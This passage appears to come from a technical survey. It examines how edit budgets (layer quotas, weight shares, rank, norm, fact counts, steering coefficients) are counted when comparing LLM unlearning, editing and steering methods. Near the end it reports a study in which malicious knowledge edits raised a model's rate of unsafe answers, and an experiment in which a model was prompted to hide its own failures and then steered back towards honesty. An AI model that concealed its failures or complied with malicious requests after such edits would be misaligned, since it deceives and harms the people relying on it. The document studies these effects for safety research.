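Many methods choose layers first, then apply a quota to each. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a model to suppress SAE features linked to dangerous knowledge. In each preselected layer, it ranks features by how much more often they fire on the forget set than on the retain set, takes the top k, and drops those whose total activation is not sufficiently higher on the forget set. So k is the maximum for each chosen layer, and every other layer has a quota of zero. On Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 68.3% to 30.9%, compared with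 34.5% for RMU, and preserved more harmless biology knowledge. But RMU selects no features, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the quota helped.

Steering experiments can use the same coefficient on different numbers of layers. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses a coefficient of 3 in every model, but steers two layers of Qwen3.5-9B and four layers of Qwen3.5-27B. Summed over layers, the coefficients total 6 for the smaller model and 12 for the larger one.

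### Scores on different scales

Ranking features from different layers in one pool can favour layers with longer activations, because many scores grow with activation length. Suppose activations in layer 20 are three times as long as in layer 5, and a feature makes up the same share of the activation in each. Its average activation is then three times as high in layer 20, and its average squared activation is nine times as high. A pool ranked by either average will tend to fill up with features from layer 20, even if they matter no more to the behaviour.

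Selection rules in SAE unlearning differ in whether their scores depend on the length of the activations. Farrell and colleagues rank features by how often they fire, and CRISP uses a difference in firing counts and a ratio of activations. None of these measures depends on length. The scores do depend on it when Muhamed and colleagues rank by average squared activation in their final step, and when Hatua and colleagues rank by a difference between average activations. These last two rules are reasonable within one layer, but pooling features across layers would require rescaling their scores.

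Choosing a steering strength raises the same problem. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that one fixed strength would be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, so it fixes the relative norm instead.

Rescaling can also remove real differences between layers along with artificial ones. If we divide each score in the worked example by the highest score in its layer, method A's features worth 1 all receive a score of 1, the same as the feature worth 9, and rank above the feature worth 8, which scores 0.89. A better solution is to score each feature by its estimated effect on the model's final output, which has the same units in every layer. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on shrinking language models, similarly argues that weights can be ranked across layers by the estimated change in the whole model's loss, but not by a score that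 measures error only within a layer.

### Effects that do not add

Even with comparable scores, a method's total may be far from the sum of its parts. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, though they study reasoning, not safety, and measure damage to the model. One can write any weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. They delete the strongest 1% of these pieces, which in Llama 3.1 8B hold 37.6% of the squared size of the matrices.

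They made this kind of edit in layers 16 to 24, one layer at a time and then in all nine together. The table shows how far the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, fell from 57.8%.

| Layer edited | Fall in score (points) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 8.3 |
| 17 | 4.9 |
| 18 | 14.7 |
| 19 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 21.2 |
| 21 | 7.6 |
| 22 | 18.9 |
| 23 | 5.7 |
| 24 | 11.4 |
| Sum of the nine | 99.5 |
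| All nine together | 34.3 |

The sum can't be a correct prediction because the model had only 57.8 points to lose. But that limit does not explain the whole gap. The losses from layers 20 and 22 alone add up to 40.1 points, which the model could have lost, yet it lost less than that when all nine layers were edited. This is likely because the model can fail a multi-step problem at any of several steps. If edits to layers 20 and 22 each make the model fail the same problem, the two separate tests count that failure twice, while the joint test counts it once. Shihab and colleagues suggest partial redundancy across layers.

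The same happens when the edit is divided by component. Deleting the strongest pieces from the matrices that determine which tokens are attended to caused a drop of 25.1 points. The drop was 14.7 points for the matrices that carry the attended content and 17.2 for the MLPs. These drops add up to 57.0 points, but deleting all the pieces together caused a drop of 32.4.

Compensation by later layers has the opposite effect and makes a joint edit stronger than the sum of the separate edits' effects. If an edit at layer 10 removes a signal from the residual stream, a later layer may compensate by adding more of it. Suppose either of two features is enough to keep a model refusing harmful requests. Ablating both would end the refusals, but ablating one alone does nothing, so both score zero and neither a pool nor a quota would select them.

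There is some evidence of this in safety work. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), on models that process both images and text, describes backup neurons that stay dormant while the main ones work. A single search misses them, so the paper's method disables the neurons it finds and searches again, for up to three rounds. *SoK* (2025), a study of the causes of unsafe behaviour, compared editing neurons in early, middle and late groups of layers with editing neurons in all layers. Editing all layers made far more attacks succeed than the sum of the three groups' results would suggest. But the groups left out some layers in between, which may explain part of the difference.

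In the worked example, A leads B by 39 to 30. That lead would disappear if overlap among A's features reduced their total by more than 23% and B's features did not overlap. Testing the six edits together would show whether A still leads, regardless of how the edits were selected.

### Equal length at different depths

One could try to avoid scores by giving every layer a push of the same length. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested the effect of such a push at different depths of the 64-layer Qwen3-32B. This experiment is also not about safety. In 72 cases where rewording a question had turned a right answer into a wrong one, they pushed the activation at the last token of the prompt back towards its value for the original wording.

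Within each case, the push had the same absolute length at all six tested layers. That length was half the smallest distance between the two activations at any of those layers, which was always the distance at layer 40. The push therefore closed half of the gap at layer 40 and a smaller share at the other layers. The gain is the average rise in the model's raw score for the right answer relative to its highest-scoring wrong answer.

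| Layer | Gain |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.023 |
| 48 | 0.038 |
| 50 | 0.155 |
| 52 | 0.269 |
| 54 | 0.465 |
| 56 | 0.417 |

A push of the same length had about 20 times as much effect at layer 54 as at layer 40. The effect was also larger at layer 54 than at layer 56, by 0.049 (95% interval 0.007 to 0.096), so it does not simply grow with depth. The pushes were too small to produce significant differences in the number of corrected answers. Each layer had its own direction, so the experiment compares the best-motivated push at each depth rather than one identical push. This is still the relevant comparison for a budget, because a steering method would normally compute a separate direction for each layer.

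Even when steering vectors have the same length, the depth at which they are applied can reverse a result. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests whether vectors built from multiple-choice questions push a model towards an answer's meaning or towards the option index used to build them. It rescales the vectors at four depths to the same length. Meaning has the larger effect on average halfway through the network, but the index has the larger effect at later depths.

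*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) reports the closest test of how to divide a budget for a safety intervention. It steers models towards honesty and measures the result on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. On two models, it compares four ways of spreading the same total steering norm over the layers: a bell curve centred on the middle of the network, an equal split over all layers, an equal split over a band around the best single layer, and a random split. The bell curve gave the largest gain in honesty on both models.

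The two ways of adding up lengths across layers give different results here too. In a 32-layer model, a bell curve with a standard deviation of four layers and a peak of 1 has the same plain sum, about 10, as an equal spread of 0.31 per layer. Under the root of summed squares, the bell curve has a length of about 2.7 and the equal spread about 1.8. If the researchers equalised the plain sums, the bell curve had a 50% larger budget by the other rule.

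Góral and colleagues also compared the bell curve with steering at one layer, after tuning both. The bell curve did better on most of their seven models, but no single way of spreading the strength was best for every model. On Qwen 2.5 7B, steering one layer lowered honesty from 27.0 to 24.4, while the bell curve raised it to 33.9. On Mistral 7B, honesty reached 40.7 with one layer and 32.9 with the bell curve.

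This experiment divides a norm, not a number of features. No published safety study seems to rank the same feature-selection methods under both a pool and a per-layer quota, so the reversal in the worked example is possible but unmeasured. Uniform treatment of layers is still common. *Steering by Influence* (2026) applies one strength to all layers except the first and last, although its scores for useful examples concentrate in the middle layers. It leaves the division of strength among layers to future work.

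### Choosing one layer by a sweep

SAE unlearning usually edits a single layer, so that layer gets the full quota of K and the others get zero. The choice of layer then matters a great deal. Farrell and colleagues used layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, while Khoriaty and colleagues used layer 7 of the base version of the same model.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, objected that researchers often pick a layer without enough evidence, so they tested six of the 26 layers (3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23) in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. At each layer, they steered with the top 10, 50 and 100 features for cybersecurity and averaged the resulting accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions over the three feature counts. Accuracy fell most at layer 3 and progressively less at deeper layers, so they used layer 3 for all their later sparse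 autoencoder experiments.

The sweep measured forgetting but not damage, so a layer where edits damage everything would also score well. The later results suggest this is a real risk. The table compares RMU to steering with one layer-3 feature at two strengths. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Method | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
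| Original model | 37.6% | 56.8% | 49.2% | 43.8% |
| SAE steering, −200 | 29.9% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SAE steering, −500 | 27.1% | 25.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 39.8% |

At −500, SAE steering matches RMU on the hazardous questions only by reducing the model to guessing on MMLU. The layer may not be the only cause, because the researchers' formula adds the feature's direction whether or not the feature is active, unlike the clamps that Farrell and colleagues used at the same depth. Still, a sweep that included MMLU might have chosen another layer, where SAE steering might have compared better with RMU.

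*ScopeSAE* (2026) shows how a score can favour early layers for the wrong reason. One selection rule it tests sets a layer's whole activation to zero and measures the harm. This rule always chose layer 3, the earliest candidate, because deleting an early layer's output ruins everything computed after it. Steering with a few features is a much milder edit, but layer 3 was also the earliest candidate in the sweep by Wang and colleagues.

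A layer sweep on one model is a poor guide to other models. In the TOFU experiments by Hatua and colleagues, the selectivity of forgetting varied substantially between layers, and no pattern held across models. The best layer can also depend on the concept. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) finds that testing every concept at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable even when another layer would work well, though finding that layer takes extra computation.

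### The precedent from pruning

Researchers who shrink neural networks by pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero, faced the same choice years earlier. *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2020) compared a global rule, which applies one size threshold to all the weights in the network, with a uniform rule, which gives every layer the same sparsity, or share of weights removed. The global rule corresponds to the pool and the uniform rule to the quota.

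Their own method, LAMP, rescales the weights before pooling them. It divides each squared weight by the sum of that square and the squares of all larger weights in the layer. In a layer with weights 1, 2 and 3, the scores are 1/14, 4/13 and 9/9, or about 0.07, 0.31 and 1. A layer with weights 10, 20 and 30 gets the same scores, whereas a threshold on raw size would remove every weight in the first layer before removing any from the second. The largest weight in a layer always scores 1, so LAMP never removes all of a layer's weights.

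LAMP performed best in most of the tests on image classifiers, but the order of the other rules depended on the training procedure. A rule that sets each layer's share from its shape was the next best overall, but the global rule beat that rule at low sparsity when the researchers reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and then retrained. The uniform rule's accuracy depended heavily on the pruning schedule. With 1.15% of the weights left, pruning in many small steps instead of one improved its accuracy by 41.6 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for LAMP.

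In language models, how the budget is divided among layers matters mainly at high sparsity. *DLP* (2025) reports small differences between division rules at low sparsity on LLaMA 7B. At 70% sparsity, its adaptive division lowered perplexity by 65.9 compared with a uniform division under the same pruning method. A global threshold can also fail badly, with *AlphaPruning* (2024) reporting perplexities in the thousands on the same model.

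A pruned network stops working if a layer loses nearly all its weights, so every layer needs some minimum. An intervention that leaves most layers untouched carries no such risk, so these failures do not show that safety edits need quotas. *Maximum Redundancy Pruning* (2025) is more directly relevant. It derived a division of the budget among layers from each of several pruning scores, then tested every division with every score. Each score worked best with its own division. A shared quota may therefore seem fair but favour the method whose useful features happen to fit it.

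## Counting the weights that are edited

Pruning removes weights, so the number removed is a natural measure of how much it changes a network. Unlearning and knowledge editing instead usually shift many weights slightly, in a coordinated pattern. Researchers measure these edits by the share of weights that change, the rank of the change, its norm, or the number of facts edited. The same edit can be tiny by one measure and as large as possible by another.

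### Share, rank and norm

Suppose a matrix W turns an input h into an output Wh, and d is a direction of length one that the output should no longer contain. If d is a column of numbers, dᵀ is the same numbers written as a row. Ablating d in the output gives

Wh − d(dᵀWh) = (I − ddᵀ)Wh,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Storing the new matrix W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W therefore has the same effect. The change to the weights is

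W′ − W = −d(dᵀW) = −duᵀ, with uᵀ = dᵀW.

The weight in row i and column j changes by −dᵢuⱼ, which is zero only if dᵢ or uⱼ is exactly zero. That is rare in a trained network, so almost every weight changes. But every column of the change is a multiple of d. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns, so the change has rank one, and anyone who already has W needs only d to reproduce the change.

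For example, let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and let d be (0.6, 0.8). Then u is (1.2, 3), and the new matrix has the rows (1.28, −0.8) and (−0.96, 0.6). All four weights change, but the first column changes by −1.2 times d and the second by −3 times d.

The Frobenius norm is the length of a matrix treated as one long vector. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 4,096 perpendicular output directions, so an average direction accounts for 1/4,096 of the squared norm. Removing that direction changes the matrix by 1/64 of its norm, or about 1.6%.

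Zeroing only the diagonal weights of the same matrix gives the opposite pattern. If all weights are similar in size, the two edits compare as follows.

| Edit | Weights changed | Rank of the change | Norm relative to W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one direction | About 16.8 million (100%) | 1 | 1.6% |
| Set the diagonal to zero | 4,096 (0.02%) | 4,096 | 1.6% |

A cap of 1% on the share of weights would allow the diagonal edit and forbid the removal of a direction. A cap on rank would do the reverse, and a cap on the norm would treat the two as equal.

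The norm also doesn't reliably predict the effect. Removing d changes the output for an input h by −d(u · h), so an input perpendicular to u is unaffected, however large the norm is. Effects can also disappear when the weights barely change, as in the fine-tuning experiments by Glass and colleagues.

None of these measures can compare a weight edit with an activation edit. Ablating d in the activations leaves W unchanged, so the share, rank and norm of the weight change are all zero, even though the outputs are the same as with W′.

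### One fraction for three operations

The share of weights changed is a common budget for edits that target part of a matrix. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *DV-Lens* that the best share can depend on the operation. They edited 21 models, using ten factual concepts and eight shares from 0.05% to 5%.

Their unit is the column. Each column of a weight matrix is a direction that the matrix can write, and the input determines how strongly it writes it. The researchers estimated how each column affects the model's final choice of words after all the later layers have acted on it. From this they derived, for each concept and each matrix, a direction d that makes words for the concept more likely. They then selected the most relevant columns and applied one of three operations to each column w:

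- Ablation replaces w with w − αd(dᵀw), where α is the strength.
- Steering replaces w with w + α‖w‖d, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.
- Swapping ablates the old concept in one set of columns and steers another set towards a new concept.

Ablation and steering move every selected column along the same direction d, so the change to each matrix has rank one at all eight shares, even if the share grows a hundredfold.

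The table gives the best result for each operation when the researchers edited the attention and MLP matrices together. They counted only the 66 of 210 combinations of model and concept in which the unedited model gave the right answer.

| Operation | Best share of columns | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 5% | 61 of 66 |
| Steering | 0.1% to 0.2% | 28 of 66 |
| Swapping | 5% | 23 of 66 |

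A comparison at 5% would show ablation and swapping at their best and put steering at a disadvantage, while one at 0.2% would favor steering over the other two. Edits to the same share of columns can also differ in size. Steering moves a column by α‖w‖, while ablation moves it by α|dᵀw|, and |dᵀw| is never larger than ‖w‖ and is usually much smaller. Steering is therefore the larger edit at the same share and strength, which may be why it works best on few columns.

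Tuning is another possible explanation. For each model, operation and set of matrices, the researchers chose α from six values between 0.25 and 8 by testing at a share of 0.2%, then used that value at every other share. Steering did best at 0.2% or a share next to it. With a smaller α, it might also have done well at 5%.

The success counts also don't rank the operations fairly, because steering and swapping must produce a new answer, whereas ablation only has to remove the old one. Before any edit, Qwen2.5-3B completed a sentence about the location of the Grand Mosque of Paris by naming an arrondissement "of Paris, France". After one ablation, it left out those words. This counted as a success, although the model may still have encoded which country Paris is in.

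The control in this study is stronger. For each edit, Cui and colleagues took the same number of other columns with similar lengths, moved them in a random direction, and rescaled the change to match the Frobenius norm of the original edit. The real edits succeeded in 30.8% of cases on average and the random ones in 3.1%. For edits to all the matrices together, the rates were 49.5% and 3.3%. Neither the number of columns nor the size of the change can explain the gap, although they made only one random draw per edit. Because the control changes both the columns and the direction, it doesn't show how much the choice of columns contributed.

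### Whether it helps to find the right weights

Localisation means trying to find the weights responsible for a piece of knowledge. Many unlearning methods are based on the assumption that editing these weights works better than editing the same number of other weights. Testing this requires equal edit budgets, so the comparison depends on how the budget is counted.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption with causal tracing, a common way of locating facts in a model. They gave GPT-J a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and added noise to its representation of "Paris", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. Layers that brought back more of the answer's probability when restored were taken to hold more information about the fact.

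Next, they used the editing method ROME to replace each fact with a false one. ROME makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix, and they applied it at nine layers. Every edit therefore had the same rank and changed the same number of matrices, but the norm could vary. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13. If tracing picked out the best layers to edit, this correlation should have been positive. Over 652 facts, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

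ROME's average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing was also a poor predictor with other editing methods, models and measures of success. When they changed the task to resemble causal tracing more closely, tracing did predict success somewhat. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

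Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that the problem was how researchers had located the facts. Causal tracing and a faster related method, attribution patching, find components that affect the output, but these components may turn a retrieved fact into an answer rather than retrieve it. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the MLP layers that retrieve the fact. They trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations and chose the early layers over which their accuracy rose rapidly.

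They then fine-tuned three models to forget which athletes play basketball. The number of trainable weights was the same for fact lookup, causal tracing, attribution patching and a random choice of components. Two other versions had larger budgets, with one training all MLPs and the other training the whole model. The table shows how often the models still gave the correct sport, first with the type of prompt used in training and then on a four-option multiple-choice test.

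| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

At an equal budget, attribution patching is marginally better than fact lookup on the original prompt but far worse on multiple choice, so the ranking depends on the test. Training every weight in the model also worked much better on multiple choice than training only the weights that output-based methods had selected.

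Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison, this time measuring the budget as the number of individual weights set to zero. Attribution patching and causal tracing needed far fewer weights than fact lookup to eliminate correct answers on the original prompt. But only fact lookup made the forgetting carry over fully to multiple-choice questions, so under this budget it kept its advantage only on that harder test.

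The evidence is weaker for their explanation than for the result. In a related task with about six million weights set to zero, causal tracing removed 0.15% of the weights in the MLPs that extract answers and 0.13% of those in the MLPs that look up facts. That difference is small for a method that supposedly targets extraction.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments to test the assumption that identifying and modifying specific parameters removes unwanted knowledge effectively. The results again did not support localisation.

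### Knowledge planted in known weights

When a localised edit fails, it is hard to tell whether location doesn't matter or the search found the wrong weights. To separate these possibilities, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built models in which they knew where the knowledge was stored. They divided 1,200 profiles of invented people into six groups. They then continued training two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on these profiles, letting each group update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups then became the forget set and the other three the retain set.

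To measure how precisely a method targets the planted region, they score each weight by how much the method changed it, or by how far the change reversed the original training. They then compute the chance that a random weight inside the region scores higher than a random one outside it. An indiscriminate edit would get 0.5, and a perfectly targeted one would get 1.

For email addresses in the smaller model, none of the three existing methods scored much above 0.5. SimNPO scored highest, at 0.515. It trains the model against the answers the model should forget and doesn't try to locate them. SimNPO still suppressed the addresses almost as well as OracleGrad, a simple method that scored 0.915 and was told which weights were planted. A method can therefore look successful from the model's outputs while missing the weights that hold the knowledge.

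Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the addresses were gone by fine-tuning the edited models on other personal data and prompting them 200 times for each of 100 forgotten profiles. The two methods that rely on localisation, MemFlex and AlphaEdit, leaked many addresses. SimNPO leaked fewer and OracleGrad leaked the fewest. These results support localisation in principle, but not for every kind of data, because SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did on phone numbers and driver's licences.

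The methods compared were not limited to the same weights. OracleGrad could change only the 15% of eligible weights that held the forget set, AlphaEdit changed certain MLP matrices, and SimNPO was not confined to selected weights. The training objectives also differed, so OracleGrad's advantage may not come entirely from which weights it edits. Running its objective on a random 15% of the weights would test this more cleanly. Planted knowledge may also be easier to isolate than knowledge from ordinary training, and the researchers accept that memories in a normal model may not be very localised.

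### Equal numbers of editable weights

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, held the number of editable parameters equal. In their first experiment, they planted invented facts in either Qwen2.5-7B's own weights or a LoRA adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. They then made the model forget 36 facts by training either the weights or the adapter, with about six million editable parameters in each case.

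The test for where a fact was stored was very accurate, but the storage place was the better place to edit for only 17 of the 36 facts. Training the adapter worked better for 35 of them. The facts came in 18 pairs, which suggests that half were stored in each place. If so, the adapter would be the storage place for only about half the facts, even though training it almost always worked better. The experiment shows that the type of edit mattered more than the storage place, but it tells us less about how to choose among weights of the same type.

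Even here, the budgets are equal only in the number of trainable parameters. For a square matrix 4,096 numbers wide, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 trainable parameters, but the product of its two thin matrices can change all 16.8 million weights. Editing 131,072 of the model's own weights directly would change only 1/128 of the matrix. LoRA may have won partly because it can change more weights, and it might not have won under a cap on the share of weights changed.

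A second experiment avoids this problem by having every method choose from the same columns of the MLP matrices. Qian and colleagues ran ten selection methods on the larger LACUNA model, giving each the same number of editable weights. They scored each result as forgetting minus damage to other abilities, and used two training objectives, SimNPO and the older NPO from which it derives. The table gives the ranks of five methods among the ten, based on the average of 12 runs.

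| Selection method | Rank with NPO | Rank with SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Projected Causal | 1 | 8 |
| MemFlex | 2 | 1 |
| WAGLE | 3 | 7 |
| FILA | 8 | 2 |
| Random | 9 | 10 |

Projected Causal falls from first place to eighth although the model, the budget and the pool of columns are the same. To establish which selection method is best, one therefore has to specify the objective as well as equalize the number of editable weights.

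Random selection did badly here, which suggests that choosing weights carefully has some value. But on a dataset derived from TOFU, with about six million editable weights in two other models, random selection ranked third of ten methods under both objectives. The two benchmarks differ in their models, data and budgets, so it is unclear which of these determines whether careful selection helps.

Qian and colleagues propose a method that estimates how the planned update to each column would affect both forgetting and other abilities. Under this method, equal-sized selections for NPO and SimNPO on the TOFU data shared only about a quarter of their columns. On LACUNA, the method beat the chosen rivals in all six comparisons that used the NPO and SimNPO objectives, but not with a third objective, gradient difference, where it trailed Projected Causal by an average of 7.1 points across four types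 of personal data. Nearly all of that difference came from birth cities, where it trailed by 28.5 points. The two methods were within a point of each other on each of the other three types.

The model can also change what an edit achieves. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the data and the three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Models that represented the forget and retain knowledge more separately gave a better trade-off with all three. An edit budget that seems large enough for one model may therefore be too small for another.

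### Counting facts instead of weights

Papers on knowledge editing often state the budget as a number of facts. This count is easy to understand, and if each fact needs one rank-one edit, it also limits the rank of the total change, because a sum of n such edits has rank at most n. It does not limit the norm. If 100 edits have equal norms, their sum has ten times the norm of one edit when they are perpendicular and 100 times when they all point the same way.

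In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) changed facts one after another in several models and tested general knowledge, arithmetic, reasoning and reading as the edits accumulated. With Llama 2 7B, most methods preserved these abilities for fewer than 20 edits. KN caused a sharp drop in under ten edits, while PMET did little harm after hundreds. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models returned either nothing or random characters for every prompt.

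Comparing these methods would therefore have shown little difference between most of them at ten edited facts, but a large difference at several hundred. At 10,000, all three methods tested had failed.

In newer work, models keep working after many more edits but become less safe. In *SAME*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited harmless facts in Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit and then asked the model malicious questions. It gave unsafe answers to 12.3% of them after 500 edits and 21.0% after 2,000. The rate fell to 17.9% after 2,500 edits, which the researchers think may be because the model lost general ability rather than because it became safer again. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, collapsed after 3,500 edits with the same method.

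The content of the edits can matter far more than their number. Wang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits at a time and varied how many of them taught the model to agree with malicious requests. The table shows the share of unsafe answers from Llama 3 8B with edits from ZsRE, a standard set of facts. SAME, the researchers' own method, pushes each update towards the activations the model produces when told to refuse harmful questions.

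| Editing method | No malicious edits | 50 malicious edits | 500 malicious edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 13.0% | 41.7% | 57.6% |
| MEMIT | 14.1% | 28.0% | 54.3% |
| NSE | 14.4% | 28.7% | 57.7% |
| SAME | 12.4% | 26.0% | 40.3% |

The number of edits is 1,000 throughout. Among the three older methods, AlphaEdit has the lowest rate of unsafe answers when all the edits are harmless, though only by about a point. With 50 malicious edits, it has the highest rate by 13 points.

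A low rate of unsafe answers can also be a sign that the model is damaged. In Qwen3-4B, with 1,000 edits from another standard set, AlphaEdit's rate rose to 53.6% when 200 of the edits were malicious and fell to 31.0% when 500 were. Over the same range, the model's MMLU score fell from 41% to 35%. Wang and colleagues found that the model had become so impaired that it could do little more than give vague replies, which counted as safe.

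## Measuring the size and angle of an activation change

Steering doesn't change the weights, so researchers measure its size on the activations. They report the coefficient, the length of the vector they add, that length relative to the original activation, or the angle between the new activation and the concept's direction. The coefficient is the easiest to report but the hardest to compare between experiments.

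### From the coefficient to the relative norm

When steering computes x′ = x + c v, the absolute norm of the change is |c| times the length of v, and the relative norm is

‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖ = |c| ‖v‖ / ‖x‖.

Suppose the coefficient is always 2.

| Case | Length of v | Length of x | Absolute norm | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Another vector, same layer | 15 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
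| Deeper layer with longer activations | 5 | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Another model with shorter activations | 5 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

The same coefficient moves the activation by 5% to 100% of its length. Equalizing the absolute norm would correct only the second row.

*Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) uses a coefficient of 60 in a Qwen model and 2 in a Llama model to get the same relative norm, about 14%. Part of the difference comes from storing Qwen's weights in four bits each, which raised the typical activation length at layer 10 to about 430. In uncompressed models the typical length is about 50, so a coefficient of 7 would have given the same relative norm.

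*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) steers with SAE features, which takes coefficients of 8 to 14 in Llama but 200 to 1,200 in Gemma. The paper attributes this mainly to the two SAEs' feature directions differing in length. But its formula divides each direction by its length, so the coefficient equals the absolute norm of the activation change. Longer activations in Gemma are a more likely cause.

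Raj partly solves this problem by rescaling the vectors for his seven behaviours to their average length at each layer. A given coefficient then produces an activation change of the same absolute size for every behaviour at that layer. The coefficient still isn't comparable across layers or models, so he also reports the relative norm.

Ignoring these differences can produce a false finding. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. When they used the same raw coefficient for every model, the effect grew steadily with model size, suggesting that larger models were easier to steer. But the raw vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no regular relation to model size.

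They then expressed the strength as a relative norm and chose each model's layer and strength on a separate set of concepts. Steering worked at every model size, but the trend was no longer significant, at +0.31 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to +0.73). That interval still allows a moderate upward trend. The coefficient was not the only cause of the original trend, since changing the measure of success or the method for choosing the layer and strength also removed it.

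A fixed relative norm could also mislead, by making the pass rate appear to decline with model size. With a push as long as the activation itself, applied two-thirds of the way through each network, 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% of concepts passed all the tests, from the smallest model to the largest. When the layer and strength were chosen separately for each model, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%.

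Two papers can also report the same relative norm but calculate it differently. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* divides by each token's own activation length, while Raj divides by an average. The two methods give nearly the same value if activations at a layer have similar lengths. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured how much these lengths vary at the last token of question-and-answer texts. Beyond the first three layers, their standard deviation was at most 8.5% of the mean in the paper's four main models and at most 14.6% across all eight.

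Activation length varies much more across all prompt tokens than at the last one. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports a variation of 8% for the last prompt token in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but 140% over all prompt tokens, largely because the first token has an unusually long activation. If the first of 100 activations has length 500 and the rest have length 10, the average length is 14.9. A push of length 3 is then 20% of the average but 30% of the length of every activation except the first.

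### Methods that set their own dose

Some methods adjust the strength of the edit at each token, so their coefficient doesn't fix the size of the change even within one layer. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared two such methods with ordinary steering. They used a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to tell Llama 3.3 70B to hide its own failures, then steered it back towards honesty.

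They first trained a simple classifier to separate honest from dishonest activations. This gave them a direction and a boundary m. For each token they computed p, the activation's position along that direction. The three methods use the coefficient c differently:

- Fixed steering adds c times the average gap between honest and dishonest activations to every token.
- Target steering acts only if p is below m. It moves the activation to a point c standard deviations above the honest average.
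- Mirror steering also acts only if p is below m. It adds 2c(m − p), so c = 1 reflects the activation across the boundary.

The best settings for honesty were 4, 36 and 4. Comparing the methods at equal coefficients would make no sense, because the coefficients have different units.

Herbster and colleagues measured the length (L2 norm) of the change over the first 50 tokens. It rose with the coefficient under fixed steering, as the formula requires, but stayed fairly steady under the other two methods, even though a higher coefficient pushes each corrected token further. One possible reason is that stronger early corrections leave fewer later tokens below the boundary. Researchers who want to cap the size of these edits have to measure it on real text because they cannot infer it from the settings.

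Mirror steering preserved general abilities best, while fixed steering reduced scores on all three capability tests. But the researchers compared each method at its best setting, not at equal norms. Mirror steering's advantage could therefore come from making smaller changes overall as well as from choosing which tokens to change.

### Different directions at the same size

An equal norm is most useful for comparing directions at one layer. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used an equal norm to compare CAA with principal component analysis (PCA) as ways of finding a direction that switches a model's output between English and Chinese. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, and Srivastav chose the one from the top 150 of these directions that best separated the two languages.

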